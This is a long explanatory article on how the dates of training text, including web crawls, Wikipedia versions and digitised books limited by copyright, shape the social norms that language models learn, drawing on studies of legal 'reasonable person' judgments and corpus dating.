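# Temporal skew in training text and the social norms language models learn

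## What is temporal skew in training text, and why does it matter?

A language model is a program that learns to predict text from a very large body of existing writing, its training corpus. People wrote this text over many years, and it reflects their views of what is normal, fair, rude or shameful. A corpus has *temporal skew* when too much of its text comes from some dates and too little from others, relative to the period the model ought to represent. If opinions have changed since the text was written, a skewed corpus can give the model an outdated picture of what people approve and disapprove of.

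This could do harm in courts, for example, because judges often have to say what a reasonable person would think. In 1999 Kimba Wood, a judge in New York, considered a television advertisement that offered prizes for Pepsi points, including a fighter jet. She ruled that no reasonable viewer would take the jet for a real offer, and dismissed the claim. She had no easy way to find out how the teenagers in the audience understood it. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) proposes that judges in her position consult language models to check their intuitions. If a judge did so today with a model trained mostly on text from ten or twenty years ago, its answer about what people think would be based mostly on what people wrote back then.

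### Simulated reasonable people

Arbel first had to show that models answer roughly as lay people do. He reran three published studies of human judgment on up to eight models, including GPT-5 Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1, and collected nearly 10,000 simulated judgments. A model accessed through an API keeps no memory between sessions, so he could treat each session as a separate participant who had not seen the other versions of the story. In half of the set-up, he also told the model to answer as a particular person with a given age, income, religion and political party.

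One of the original studies, published in 2021 by the legal scholar Christopher Jaeger, was about negligence. Participants read about accidents in which someone had skipped a precaution. They rated skipping it 4.98 points more negligent on a 21-point scale when told that 90% of people take the precaution than when told that 10% do. Whether the precaution was worth its cost made a difference of only 1.1 points, which could be chance. Law textbooks instead give priority to weighing the cost against the likely harm, and treat custom only as evidence. Like the lay participants, the models gave custom more weight than cost, but both effects were larger. Custom moved their ratings by 9.71 points and cost by 4.41.

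In Roseanna Sommers's study of consent, a customer buys an item only for the reward points and plans to give the item away. People said that a lie about the points would matter more to him than a lie about what the item is, even though they also said he had consented more fully when the lie was about the points. Seven of the eight models matched people on each half of that pattern. In the last study, about a $2.99 fee that a company had hidden in the fine print, all eight models ranked the fee as lay people do: likely to stand up in court, only partly consented to, and unfair. Five of the eight came closer to lay respondents than to respondents from Harvard and Yale law schools, but eight models are too few to prove much. Arbel thinks models are better at telling what matters to people than how much it matters.

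Jaeger's experiment also separates two kinds of social norm: shared views of what people do (descriptive norms) and of what they ought to do (injunctive norms). His participants heard a descriptive norm, the 90% or the 10%, and gave an injunctive judgment. The models did the same, using percentages that Arbel supplied. A judge with a real case seldom has such a figure, and without it the model's estimate of common practice has to come from its training text. The trials show that models can reason from a current norm once someone states it. They could hardly have shown whether the models have learned the current norm, because the human answers come from papers from 2020 and 2021, and a model whose norms were five years out of date would have passed.

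Arbel himself warns that training data freeze a society's norms at one moment, producing a "democratic lag" in which models reflect past majorities. A court in 2025, for example, might judge negligence with a model from before the pandemic or #MeToo. Arbel does not measure this lag. It matters most where the legal test is a question of fact. Whether an advertisement would mislead a reasonable consumer depends on what consumers now believe, so an outdated answer is wrong. The lag matters less where courts set a standard regardless of common opinion, as when they weigh a precaution's cost against the harm. In practice, negligence law uses both kinds of test.

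Stale evidence is not new in law. Arbel notes that when the US Federal Trade Commission reviewed its rules on "made in the USA" labels in 2020, it relied on a quarter-century-old consumer survey. But a survey has a date, so readers can tell how old it is.

### The value-lock argument of 2021

The worry predates Arbel's name for it. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) warned of "value-lock", in which software that relies on a language model keeps older, less inclusive understandings in circulation after society has moved on. They started from social movements, which work partly by changing language. As Black Lives Matter grew, Wikipedia editors covered shootings of Black people sooner and more fully, and they also went back to write up earlier cases. A model trained before that change misses it, and one trained afterwards may miss much of it too,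 because a new way of framing events makes up little of a huge corpus and a movement that the press ignored leaves little text behind. They thought even large companies probably could not retrain often enough to keep up, given the computing costs.

Later that year *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), a survey of risks by a group mostly at DeepMind, adopted the argument under the name "value lock-in" and added that a widely used model might slow the change itself. People pick up the model's phrasing and their writing goes into the next corpus, so the old usage lasts longer. One habit that could persist this way, in their example, was calling any doctor or lawyer "he". As evidence they could cite Lazaridou and colleagues, who had found that models did worse on text from outside the period of their training data, that larger models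 did no better, and that fresh data helped. Those findings were about predicting words, so in 2021 applying them to values was an inference, though a reasonable one.

The forecast about retraining has held up poorly. Bender, Gebru and colleagues were writing about GPT-3, and four years later Arbel could test GPT-5 Chat and seven competing models. But frequent retraining addresses only half of the argument. It solves the problem of models that are never updated, but does much less about a corpus in which each year's new writing joins an enormous stock of old writing. The first difficulty with such a corpus is defining "new".

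### Four dates

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the text of the corpus. The result is a base model. Much of the corpus comes from crawls. A crawl is a dated collection of web pages, such as a release from Common Crawl, an organization that copies large parts of the web and shares the copies. In post-training, developers train the base model further on chosen examples and on ratings of its answers, which shapes how it replies to users.

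Take a forum post from 2011 in which an office manager complains about staff who want to work from home. A crawler copies the page in 2023. A developer trains a model on that crawl in 2024, and in 2026 somebody asks the model whether it is unprofessional to work from home. The post has a date of writing, a date of crawling, a date of training and a date of use, and they span fifteen years. Only the date of writing says whose norms it expresses. Stańczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, use remote work to make the same point. Norms, in their account, are equilibria that people keep renegotiating, and a model with mostly pre-COVID text could go on repeating an assumption that many industries have since dropped. (The example is hypothetical; they did not test a model for it.)

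Users usually see a fifth date, the knowledge cutoff, which is when the training text stops by the developer's account. The cutoff shows how recent the newest text is, but not how old most of the text is. One of Arbel's remedies for democratic lag is to label each model with its cutoff so that users can allow for later changes in opinion. The label would help with events but could mislead users about norms, because a user who sees "2024" may correct for two missing years when most of the text behind the answer is much older. A more useful figure would be the *effective date*, the date whose text or opinions a model matches best. It can fall years before the cutoff, and researchers have to estimate it by testing the model.

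The date of writing is a less reliable guide to the age of the assumptions in AI-written text, which a language model has generated or substantially edited. A page written in 2025 may contain assumptions that the model learned from older pages.

What counts as skew also depends on the period the model should represent, which is not always the present. Hacohen and Elkin-Koren (2026) point out in *Majoritarian Signals* that courts judge reasonable care by the conditions at the time of the alleged negligence. In a patent dispute, the relevant date is that of the invention, while whether a brand name has become an ordinary word depends on what consumers think at the time of the lawsuit. A model that reflects current opinions could therefore be misleading in a case about a 2016 accident. Some researchers deliberately build historical models by training them only on text from before a chosen date.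 Arbel suggests that a strong historical model might have settled some arguments about what old laws meant to their first readers.

### A weighted average

Simple arithmetic shows how a corpus can lag behind opinion even when it contains plenty of recent text. Divide the corpus into periods. Let *w* be the share of the corpus that comes from a period, and *a* the rate of approval of some conduct in that period's text. The approval rate of the whole corpus is the sum of *w* × *a* over all periods. With invented figures for three periods:

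| Period | Share of corpus (*w*) | Approval (*a*) | *w* × *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| Middle | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Most recent | 30% | 70% | 21% |
| Whole corpus | 100% | | 52% |

Approval today is 70%, 18 points higher than in the corpus. Each period's contribution to that gap is its share of the corpus multiplied by its distance from today's figure. The oldest text is 40 points away and makes up a fifth of the corpus, so it contributes 8 points. The middle period is only 20 points away, but it contributes more, 10 points, because it makes up half the corpus.

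If approval had never changed, skew would not have produced a gap. The same corpus can also be further behind on one norm than on another. If approval had stayed at 30% through the middle period and only recently jumped to 70%, the same shares would give an average of 42%, and the gap would be 28 points. A model may therefore have no single effective date, and we should expect it to lag most on norms that change quickly.

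Real figures are harder to get. To calculate the shares, researchers need dates for billions of pages, and the next section covers the measured ages of web text. For approval, they can use surveys such as the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries about their values in repeated waves since 1981. But a survey samples the population, while a corpus contains only what people wrote and someone kept, so the two could differ in every period even without temporal skew.

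### Why the average is only a baseline

The 52% figure describes the corpus. It would describe a model's answers only if the model drew its opinions at random from its training text, which is doubtful for several reasons.

First, models reproduce the distinct groups in their training data instead of averaging them. Hacohen and Elkin-Koren describe an earlier experiment in which they trained an image generator on 10,000 pictures that showed either two circles or ten. The model could produce other numbers, but when they asked for 1,000 new pictures, the output leaned heavily towards two and ten rather than numbers in between. If language models treat opinions similarly, a corpus at 52% approval would yield a mixture of approving and disapproving answers, and few lukewarm ones.

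The way software picks words from the model's predictions can then distort the mixture. Weidinger and colleagues drew attention to a common method that always takes the most probable next word. If the answer depends on one word, a corpus that averages 52% approval would produce an approving answer every time. Swapping the shares of the oldest and most recent text in the table lowers the average to 48%. That small change in the age of the text would make every answer disapproving, in a society where 70% of people approve.

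This kind of exaggeration is easy to mistake for the effect of outdated training data. Hacohen and Elkin-Koren cite a model that in 2022 showed women in 3% of its pictures of judges, when over a third of American judges were women. They take this as a sign of outdated training data, and they may be right. But a model that overproduces the most common case would give the same result even if it were trained on current photographs, so the figure alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

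A model's answers also depend on the prompt. The model predicts text that fits what comes before it, so a question that names a year, or uses the idiom of one, makes answers that fit that year more likely. Cues without dates also change the answers. In the negligence study, Arbel had his models play people described in the prompt, with no change to the training text. Their error on the effect of cost fell from 5.64 points to 3.30, while their error on the effect of custom rose from 3.52 to 4.72.

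People also write *about* norms, not only from within them. A historian writing in 2020 about segregation adds recent text about an old norm, and probably condemns it. A campaigner in 1950 may have written what most people would accept only decades later. The Wikipedia editors whom Bender, Gebru and colleagues mention were producing new text about old events. Counting words by date misclassifies all of this text, or at least classifies it doubtfully. Arbel's negligence results show a hint of the same problem. His models followed the lay ranking of custom over cost, but they were far more sensitive to cost than Jaeger's participants. One explanation he offers is that the models had also learned from legal writing that cost ought to count.

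Finally, post-training influences the norms a model learns. In the usual sequence, described by Stańczak and colleagues, developers first train the model on high-quality examples. People then compare pairs of its answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and its scores steer further training. These raters are far fewer than the millions who wrote the corpus, and their judgments are generally much more recent. Developers can also deliberately push a model away from its corpus. Google did this with its Gemini image generator to vary the race and sex of the people it drew, and in early 2024 the generator was depicting founding fathers of the United States as Black.

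Such pressure could hide an old norm, or create a gap between models and people that has nothing to do with old text. In the consent study, people rated the customer's consent at 3.68 or 4.72 on a seven-point scale, depending on the lie, while the models rated it at 2.08 or 2.42. Arbel suspects that post-training made the models stricter about consent, but says he cannot show this with his design. He did not test base models and leaves that comparison to future work.

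## How old is the web text that models learn from?

To replace the invented shares in that table with real ones, researchers would have to know when people wrote each page of a corpus. They usually have only the crawl date, which is the latest a page could have been written. Since 2021, several groups have found ways to estimate the writing date more closely, but none of these methods is complete.

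### How Common Crawl chooses its pages

Common Crawl has scanned the public web regularly since 2008. In *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), who all work for the foundation that runs the crawler, trace the web text behind GPT, Llama, Falcon and PaLM to Common Crawl. The median crawl lasts 13.1 days, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026). Each crawl samples what is online during that time, including older pages that nobody has taken down.

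Much of each crawl comes from addresses that the crawler has visited before. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that 0.7 billion of that crawl's 2.14 billion pages had addresses new to the archive, and the other two thirds were return visits. Common Crawl also found that 56% of the 2.94 billion addresses in a spring 2017 crawl had been in the previous month's crawl.

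Common Crawl revisits pages by design. Before each crawl, its software lists addresses from the previous crawl's database and ranks them by harmonic centrality, a score that is high for sites that the rest of the web can reach in few links. It also adds new addresses. For the January 2018 crawl, it took some from sitemaps (the lists that websites publish of their own pages), found others by following up to four links from the home pages of prominent sites, and picked more at random from the December crawl. A page that is new to the crawler may be an article from last week or a forum thread from 2006.

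A count of new and repeated addresses doesn't measure the age of the text. A crawler can collect new text when it returns to a newspaper's front page, and old text when it first visits an abandoned blog. Paris and colleagues studied how much the crawls from 2020 to 2025 overlap, and could explain the pattern only by assuming that about 40% of domains form a permanent core that appears in every crawl, while the rest appear in some and not others. A core domain may publish daily or may not have changed since 2009, and in both cases its old pages can enter the archive repeatedly.

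Some web servers send a "last modified" date with the page. *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl* (Thompson, 2024) uses these dates to look back in time within a single crawl, but fewer than one in five responses include this date.

### From crawl to corpus

Before training on a crawl, developers extract the plain text from each page, throw out most of it, and then try to remove duplicates. C4, for years one of the most widely used open corpora, is an example of severe filtering. Colin Raffel and colleagues made it from the crawl of April 2019. They kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark and had at least three words. They dropped pages with fewer than five sentences, pages with any word from a list of obscenities, and pages that software was less than 99% sure were in English. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021)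 reports 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the English part of the crawl before this cleaning and 156 billion after it.

None of these rules uses dates. A well-punctuated essay from 2008 passes as easily as one from 2019, so the mix of ages in the corpus depends on which pages the crawler collected.

Removing duplicates affects the age of the text. Exact matching catches only identical copies, so developers often use fuzzy matching, which also treats two pages as duplicates if most of their text is the same. But an updated page usually shares most of its text with the old version. If a staff handbook drops one sentence about how women should dress and keeps the rest, the software will treat the new version as a duplicate of the old one. A developer who keeps only one version may lose the new one, while keeping both lets old versions accumulate. *TiC-LM* (2025) built a corpus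 of 2.9 trillion tokens from 114 monthly crawls between 2013 and 2024. By default, it removed duplicates within each month but not between months, because matching across months might delete pages in which only a few key facts had changed.

### Looking pages up in the Internet Archive

Dodge and colleagues made the first serious attempt to date C4. They drew a million addresses from it at random and looked up when the Internet Archive, which has saved copies of web pages since the 1990s, first recorded each one. By this measure, 92% of the pages dated from 2011 to 2019, the year of the crawl. The rest formed a long tail, with a noticeable amount of text from 10 to 20 years before the crawl.

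The method has errors in both directions. The Archive sometimes finds a page many months after its author wrote it, which makes the page look too young. An address that the Archive first saved in 2005 may have held quite different text by 2019, which makes the text look too old. The Archive also had records for only about 65% of C4's addresses, so the age of the other 35% is unknown.

Text can also be much older than its web address, which is a bigger problem. The website that contributes the most text to C4 is Google's patent search, and many of its patents were scanned from paper documents. The Archive dates a scanned patent, a digitized sermon or a transcribed letter from when it went online. The sample also counts each address once, whether it holds a long patent or a short blog post, while a model trains on all the tokens. The 92% is therefore best read as an estimate of the share of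 pages that went online in those nine years. The share of C4's words that people wrote in that period is probably lower.

Even so, the estimate is useful for calculating a weighted average. Suppose approval of some conduct was 40 points lower than today in the oldest 8% of the text, and on average 10 points lower in the other 92%. The oldest text would lower the corpus average by about 3 points and the newer text by about 9. For a norm that has changed recently, web text from the preceding decade therefore affects the average more than the oldest text does.

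C4 comes from a single web crawl, while newer corpora combine dozens. Combining crawls adds recent text, but each older crawl also adds text that was already old when it was collected.

### Which Wikipedia does a model predict best?

In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) addressed the question by testing models. They used Wikipedia because it keeps every past version of every article, with an exact date. They took 5,000 of its most heavily edited articles, downloaded the version that was live in each month from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured how well a model predicted each version.

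Their measure was perplexity. A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its *loss* on a text is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that did come next, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and a model tends to score low on wording it has already seen, especially many times.

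For each month, Cheng and colleagues gave the model the first 512 tokens of every article as it stood then. They dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of the perplexities, since a page can, for example, briefly turn into a redirect, and averaged the rest. They then rescaled each model's averages to run from 0 to 1, because raw perplexities from unrelated models are not comparable. They call the month with the lowest score the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia, and it applies only to that source. The test needs no access to the training data, and its results were stable with as few as 100 articles. Models of different sizes trained on the same data had the same effective cutoff.

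| Model | Web crawls in its training text | Official copy of Wikipedia | Versions it predicted best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, GPT-J, GPT-Neo | 2013 to 2020 | March 2020, included three times | March 2020 |
| RedPajama | 2019 to 2023 | March 2023 | Mid-2019 |
| FalconRW | 2008 to February 2023 | None | About January 2020 |

RedPajama's developers deliberately included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the model trained on RedPajama fit article versions from nearly four years earlier best. To find out why, Cheng and colleagues searched the training sets, nearly 4 trillion tokens in total, using the opening of each article as a query and taking the ten closest matches. They counted a match as a version of the article if it differed from some monthly version by less than 20% of its length, and assigned it to the month whose version it most resembled. In RedPajama, over 80% of the Wikipedia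 text they found was from before 2023.

That percentage is less surprising than it sounds, since only versions from the first few months of 2023 could have counted as newer. The old versions got in because each crawl picked up Wikipedia pages as they stood at the time, along with copies on other websites. FalconRW's developers excluded Wikipedia's own site, but the corpus still contained its articles because other sites republish them. The filters for duplicates also missed many copies. C4 contained pairs of pages that differed only in their spacing, and RedPajama contained exact copies. Elsewhere, second copies got through because their citation numbers were different. The official 2023 copy typically appeared only once, so older versions from the crawls outnumbered it.

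Models trained on the Pile, a corpus from 2020, show that the outcome is avoidable. The Pile has relatively little crawled text, and its makers included the March 2020 Wikipedia three times. All three models in the first row of the table match that month sharply. Pythia's developers also trained a version on the Pile with duplicates removed, which provides something close to a controlled experiment. That version lost the sharp match and fitted earlier articles better, because removing the deliberate copies gave the accidental ones more influence.

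Findings about Wikipedia may not fully carry over to opinions. Each new version of a Wikipedia article replaces the last, so a model can fit the 2019 version better than the 2023 one, or the reverse. Most opinion on the web accumulates instead. A 2011 forum post about working from home stays online even after a 2022 post disagrees with it. Newspaper articles accumulate in the same way, and Cheng and colleagues tested those too. They collected 500 *New York Times* articles a month from January 2016 to July 2020 and ran them through models whose crawls ended in 2020. Perplexity rose in early 2020, about when the crawls stopped. For this kind of text, the knowledge cutoff roughly matched the end of the training data, but the test doesn't show how much of that data was old.

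### Training on one year at a time

An early experiment suggested that the date of a crawl affects the model trained on it, even though each crawl contains a lot of old text. In *No News is Good News*, Ngo, Araújo and colleagues (2021) trained small models on samples from the 2013, 2016 and 2020 crawls and tested them on sentences from 2011 news stories. The later the crawl, the worse the model predicted the old news.

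Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, have since done this on a much larger scale, with three public corpora made from Common Crawl (FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC). They sorted each corpus by the year of the crawl, so the 2022 portion contains pages written in 2022 and pages from long before.

They first measured the text itself. In all three corpora, pages grew longer from 2013 onwards and became easier to compress. The mix of topics and parts of speech moved steadily away from that of 2013. They also computed an embedding for each document, which is a list of numbers that is similar for documents with similar meanings. The average embedding moved further from the 2013 average almost every year. By the end, the drift within a single corpus was about as large as the difference between DCLM and Nemotron in 2013, and half as large as the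 difference between FineWeb and DCLM.

Some of this drift comes from the crawler. The sharpest yearly change in every corpus fell in 2017, when the number of distinct websites doubled in FineWeb and tripled in the other two. In January of that year, Common Crawl had added every page it could reach within two links of the top million domains in Alexa's traffic ranking, and it was also using donated lists of European domains. A comparison of attitudes in the 2016 and 2017 crawls would therefore partly reflect the change in which websites were included. AI-written pages probably add to the drift after 2022, but they cannot explain a trend that started nine years earlier. The corpora's quality filters don't seem to explain it either, since the average scores in FineWeb and DCLM hardly changed over the years.

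For the main experiment, Thomas and colleagues trained a separate model on each year of each corpus. Every model had 411 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and was trained on about 8.2 billion tokens, so the models differed only in the crawls that supplied their training text. The researchers then had each model predict text from every year.

Call the loss of a model trained on year *s* and tested on year *t* *L*(*s*, *t*). Comparing these losses directly would mislead, because the text of some years is harder to predict for any model. The fix is to subtract the loss of the model that trained on the test year itself:

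excess loss = *L*(*s*, *t*) − *L*(*t*, *t*)

In an invented example, the 2014 model has a loss of 3.10 on text from 2022, and the 2022 model has a loss of 3.00 on the same text. The 2014 model's excess loss is 0.10. Since perplexity is *e* to the power of the loss, its perplexity is about 10.5% higher. This is the effect of learning from crawls eight years too old, after allowing for how hard the 2022 text is.

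In all three corpora, the excess loss was smallest when the training and test years were close together, and it grew smoothly as they moved apart. For the same gap in years, models did worse on text from after their training year than on text from before it.

Thomas and colleagues attribute this to time running in one direction but don't elaborate. The way crawls accumulate would explain much of it. A 2022 crawl still contains many pages from 2014 and earlier, along with later writing about those years, so a model trained on it has in effect been trained for the 2014 test. A 2014 crawl contains nothing about COVID-19. New names and topics also enter the language faster than old ones disappear.

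If that is right, the experiment understates how much writing has changed, because the 2014 and 2022 portions share some old text. This makes them more alike than text written in those two years would be.

Including older text can also measurably worsen a model's predictions of new text. In a further test, Thomas and colleagues trained some models on all the FineWeb text up to a given year and others on only the last five years of it, then compared how well they predicted text from the following year. The models trained on only the last five years usually did better on web text and medical abstracts, but there was no clear difference on scientific preprints.

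These results measure how well models predict text, not which norms they learn. A model trained on the 2014 crawls may predict 2022 text poorly because of vaccine names, new products and cookie notices, yet its answers about what is rude may match those of 2022 readers. A model could also predict 2022 text well and give answers that those readers would reject. For example, two 500-word advice columns could be identical except that one calls it acceptable to ask a job applicant about her plans for children and the other calls it unacceptable. A model's average loss would barely differ between them. Excess loss can show that crawls from different years teach models different things, but finding out whether those things include what people approve of requires testing models with questions about approval.

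### Does later training remove the effect?

The last stages of training use recent material, which might make the age of the earlier text matter less. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tested a version of this idea in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They built four versions of C4, leaving out everything crawled after 2013, 2016, 2019 or 2022, and trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on each. They then fine-tuned the models, or trained them further on examples of a particular task, using five tasks drawn from news, Twitter and scientific papers. For each task, they fine-tuned every model separately on each year's training examples and tested it on every year's test examples.

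Fine-tuning on examples from the right year did not make up for older pretraining text. Among models fine-tuned this way, those whose pretraining text came from nearer the test year still tended to do better. On average, a model lost 0.41 points for each year between its pretraining data and the test, and about seven times as much, 2.84 points, for each year between its fine-tuning data and the test.

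Individual tasks varied widely around these averages. On one news task, a year's mismatch in fine-tuning lowered scores by 5.63 points, and a year's mismatch in pretraining lowered them by 0.59. On the scientific task, the two effects were nearly equal, at 0.24 and 0.23. Longpre and colleagues also found, as Thomas and colleagues later did, that scores fell faster when the test was newer than the pretraining text than when it was older, although the 2022 model did worse than earlier ones on tests from the Obama years.

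The effect also depended on model size. In models with only 20 million parameters, a one-year mismatch in pretraining lowered performance by only 0.08 points on average, with almost no consistent pattern. Longpre and colleagues suggest that such small models lack the capacity to detect subtle signs of when a text was written. If so, the much larger models now in use could be more sensitive to the age of their text, but two model sizes are not enough to establish a trend. The post-training that current chatbots go through also changes a model more than fine-tuning on a narrow task does.

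## What do digitised books and newspapers add, and which decades are missing?

Hardly anyone wrote for the web before the 1990s, so a model needs scanned or retyped print to learn earlier norms from the people who held them. The amount of this text varies greatly by decade, largely because of copyright.

### What developers can copy freely

American copyright in older published works lasts up to 95 years from publication. Works from 1930 became free to use on January 1, 2026, so developers can now copy anything published in the US before 1931. Books published from then through 1963 lost their protection after 28 years unless the owner renewed it, and most owners never did. Most American books from the 1950s are therefore free as well, but somebody has to check the renewal records for each title, and many open collections include only books from before the cutoff that makes everything free.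 For books still in copyright, developers need permission or a successful legal defense. The cutoff moves forward by one year each January, and at this pace it will not cover the whole of the 1950s until 2055. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes an open training corpus whose books were collected when the cutoff was 1929.

In many other countries, copyright lasts for 70 years after the author's death, so clearing a book means finding out when its author died. In *Common Corpus*, Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) describe a two-trillion-token corpus built from out-of-copyright and openly licensed text. For many European collections, they avoided looking up death dates by keeping only titles published before 1884, which are out of copyright even if the author lived for another 70 years. Their Dutch and Spanish books therefore end nearly half a century before the American ones.

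In *Institutional Books 1.0*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) analyzed the records of all 1,075,899 volumes that Harvard Library contributed to Google Books. They released the text of the 983,004 that are out of copyright, about 242 billion tokens. Of the volumes they could date, 89% came from 1820 to 1920. The count fell from 131,338 volumes for 1900–1909 to 3,274 for the 1950s, a fortieth as many. About a third of the collection had no usable date, including periodicals, whose catalog dates often describe the whole run.

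Today's copyright cutoff doesn't explain all of this decline. The number of volumes halves between the 1900s and the 1910s and falls by another two thirds in the 1920s, although nearly all the American books from those decades are now out of copyright. The fall in the 1920s is partly because Harvard began working with Google in 2006, when the American cutoff was 1923. In *Biblio bizarre*, a post about Google's word-frequency data, Schmidt noticed that Harvard's books seem to drop out of that data at 1922. The fall in the 1910s must have some other cause.

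Bookshops have had a similar gap. According to Fortune's *Copyright actually keeps many books off the market study says* (2013), the legal scholar Paul Heald found that Amazon was selling far more titles new from the 1850s than from the 1950s. Yet publishers had put out many more books in the 1950s. The American Conservative reported that he also found Amazon sold roughly as many titles from the 1880s as from the 1980s, although eight times as many books appeared in the 1980s.

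### Are the middle decades really missing?

Libraries have scanned plenty of books from the middle of the twentieth century. HathiTrust, a digital library founded by Google and large research libraries, holds over 18 million volumes, and their number grows steadily from decade to decade, as Mazières and Poibeau (2025) show in *MajinBook*. Mid-century text is in short supply because outsiders cannot download the volumes still in copyright, and researchers have to analyze them inside HathiTrust's secure system.

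Newspapers fill some of the gap. Common Corpus includes 21 million digitized American newspapers from 1690 to 1963 and German ones up to 1957. The American set can run past 1930 because many newspapers never renewed their copyrights either. But a collection that ends in 1963 may still contain very little from the 1950s.

Developers can also use shadow libraries, websites such as Library Genesis and Z-Library where people share books without the owners' permission. Mazières and Poibeau counted 77.6 million items in these two sites' catalogs. The number of PDFs, many of them scans, increases steadily by decade, much like HathiTrust's volumes, while the number of e-books rises sharply towards the present. Publishers make e-books of new titles and of old ones that still sell, so a forgotten advice book from 1955 is unlikely to have one.

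Books3 allows a more direct test. It is a collection of about 200,000 books that developers used widely until a copyright complaint forced its removal. *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books* (Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues, 2025) checked how many of 593 bestselling novels it contained. The table compares these results with the Harvard volumes.

| Decade | Dated volumes from Harvard | Bestselling novels also in Books3 |
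|---|---|---|
| 1900s | 131,338 | |
| 1910s | 66,737 | |
| 1920s | 22,601 | |
| 1930s | 4,960 | |
| 1940s | 4,349 | |
| 1950s | 3,274 | 59% of 64 |
| 1960s | 2,735 | 62% of 76 |
| 1970s | 3,057 | 66% of 89 |
| 1980s | 2,433 | 78% of 96 |
| 1990s | 2,493 | 92% of 97 |
| 2000s | 895 | 92% of 92 |
| 2010s | 148 | 85% of 79 |

The Books3 figures show a shortage in the middle decades, but a much milder one than the near-absence in the Harvard collection. They probably overstate coverage of the 1950s, because Madhusudan and colleagues included only novels that they could find online, and bestsellers are the books most likely to stay in print. The matching may also have counted different books with the same title, since the same comparison found 7.6% of the 2010s bestsellers in Project Gutenberg, a volunteer library that distributes almost nothing still in copyright. The upward trend is more believable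 than any single percentage, but it describes only the coverage of bestsellers, not the share of Books3 that comes from each decade.

A gap like this matters most for norms that changed during it. Suppose opinion about married women working for pay shifted mainly between 1940 and 1980. A corpus of open books and recent web pages would have plenty of text from before and after the change, but little of the argument in between. The model would learn about it mostly from later writers, who already knew how it had ended.

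### How much of a mainstream corpus is old print?

Some book sources are public knowledge. *Did the Neurons Read your Book?* (2023) notes that the open RedPajama corpus contains both Project Gutenberg and Books3. Mazières and Poibeau report in *Canons in the Shadows* that DeepSeek has named shadow libraries as a source of training data, and that court cases have revealed that Meta and Anthropic used them too. In 2025, the judge in the Anthropic case found that the company had also bought and scanned millions of printed books. But the companies have not published the dates of these books or how much of the training text they make up.

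The size of the archives does give a rough estimate of the largest share of training text that out-of-copyright print could supply. Langlais and colleagues put the training text of recent, publicly documented models at 14 to 36 trillion tokens. Their own collection of cultural heritage text, mostly scanned books and newspapers at least 80 years old, has 886 billion tokens. Used once in full, it would make up 6.3% of the smallest of those training corpora and 2.5% of the largest. Harvard's books alone would make up 1.7% of the smallest and 0.7% of the largest.

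The true share is probably lower for a developer who relies on crawls. Langlais and colleagues examined the 1,000 largest websites in FineWeb and found that less than 2% of the pages overlapped with their corpus. The share could be higher if a developer repeats the archives, as the Pile does with Wikipedia.

If approval of some conduct was 60 points lower in old print than it is today, old print would lower the corpus average by about 4 points if it made up 6.3% of the corpus, and by 1.5 points if it made up 2.5%. For a general-purpose model, old print may well have less influence than web text from the past 15 years because there is much less of it. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) reports that developers would prefer more recent books, because old ones can reflect a very different world.

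### Two corpora for historical models

The builders of historical models want to capture that different world, so they train on old print alone. Two teams published English-language examples in 2026. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a corpus called TypewriterCorpus, and *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger one that runs to the end of 1930. Levine and colleagues chose that date because everything published in the US up to then is now out of copyright.

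| | TypewriterCorpus | talkie's corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Last year of text | 1913 | 1930 |
| Size | 54 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
| Contents | 97.7% Harvard books; 1.7% British Library books; small amounts of parliamentary debate, trial records and other text | Books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law, in unstated proportions |
| Main defense against later text | Publication dates, plus rules that remove library stamps and other modern additions | Software that looks for word sequences too modern for the period |
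| Later events the model knew about | The founding of Czechoslovakia (1918) | The New Deal, the United Nations and the division of Germany |

TypewriterCorpus consists almost entirely of the holdings of a single university library. Luo and colleagues added debates, court proceedings, pamphlets and dialogues for variety, but everything outside the two book collections makes up 0.6% of the tokens. They list the tilt towards American and British sources as a limitation. Talkie's corpus should cover more kinds of writing because it includes newspapers and magazines, but it is impossible to say how much more without knowing the proportions.

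Filtering narrowed TypewriterCorpus further. Luo and colleagues kept only Harvard volumes that scored above 92 out of 100 on two measures of scan quality, which left 52.7 billion tokens of the full collection's roughly 106 billion in English. (Date limits and a different way of counting tokens explain some of the loss.) The British Library's nineteenth-century books shrank even more, to 0.9 billion tokens. *Neural Language Models for Nineteenth-Century English* (2021) reported 5.1 billion after an earlier team's own processing. If cheap paper and worn type scan badly, this kind of filter will remove more penny pamphlets than leather-bound treatises, and the corpus will underrepresent the people who wrote and read pamphlets, though neither team has tested this.

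### Scanning errors and repairs

Optical character recognition (OCR), the software that turns a picture of a page into text, makes many mistakes with old print. Levine and colleagues measured the effect of these mistakes by training models on two versions of the same pre-1931 texts, one from conventional OCR and one typed out by people. For the same amount of computing, the models trained on OCR text reached only 30% of the performance of those trained on typed text. Simple automatic cleaning of the OCR text raised that to 70%.

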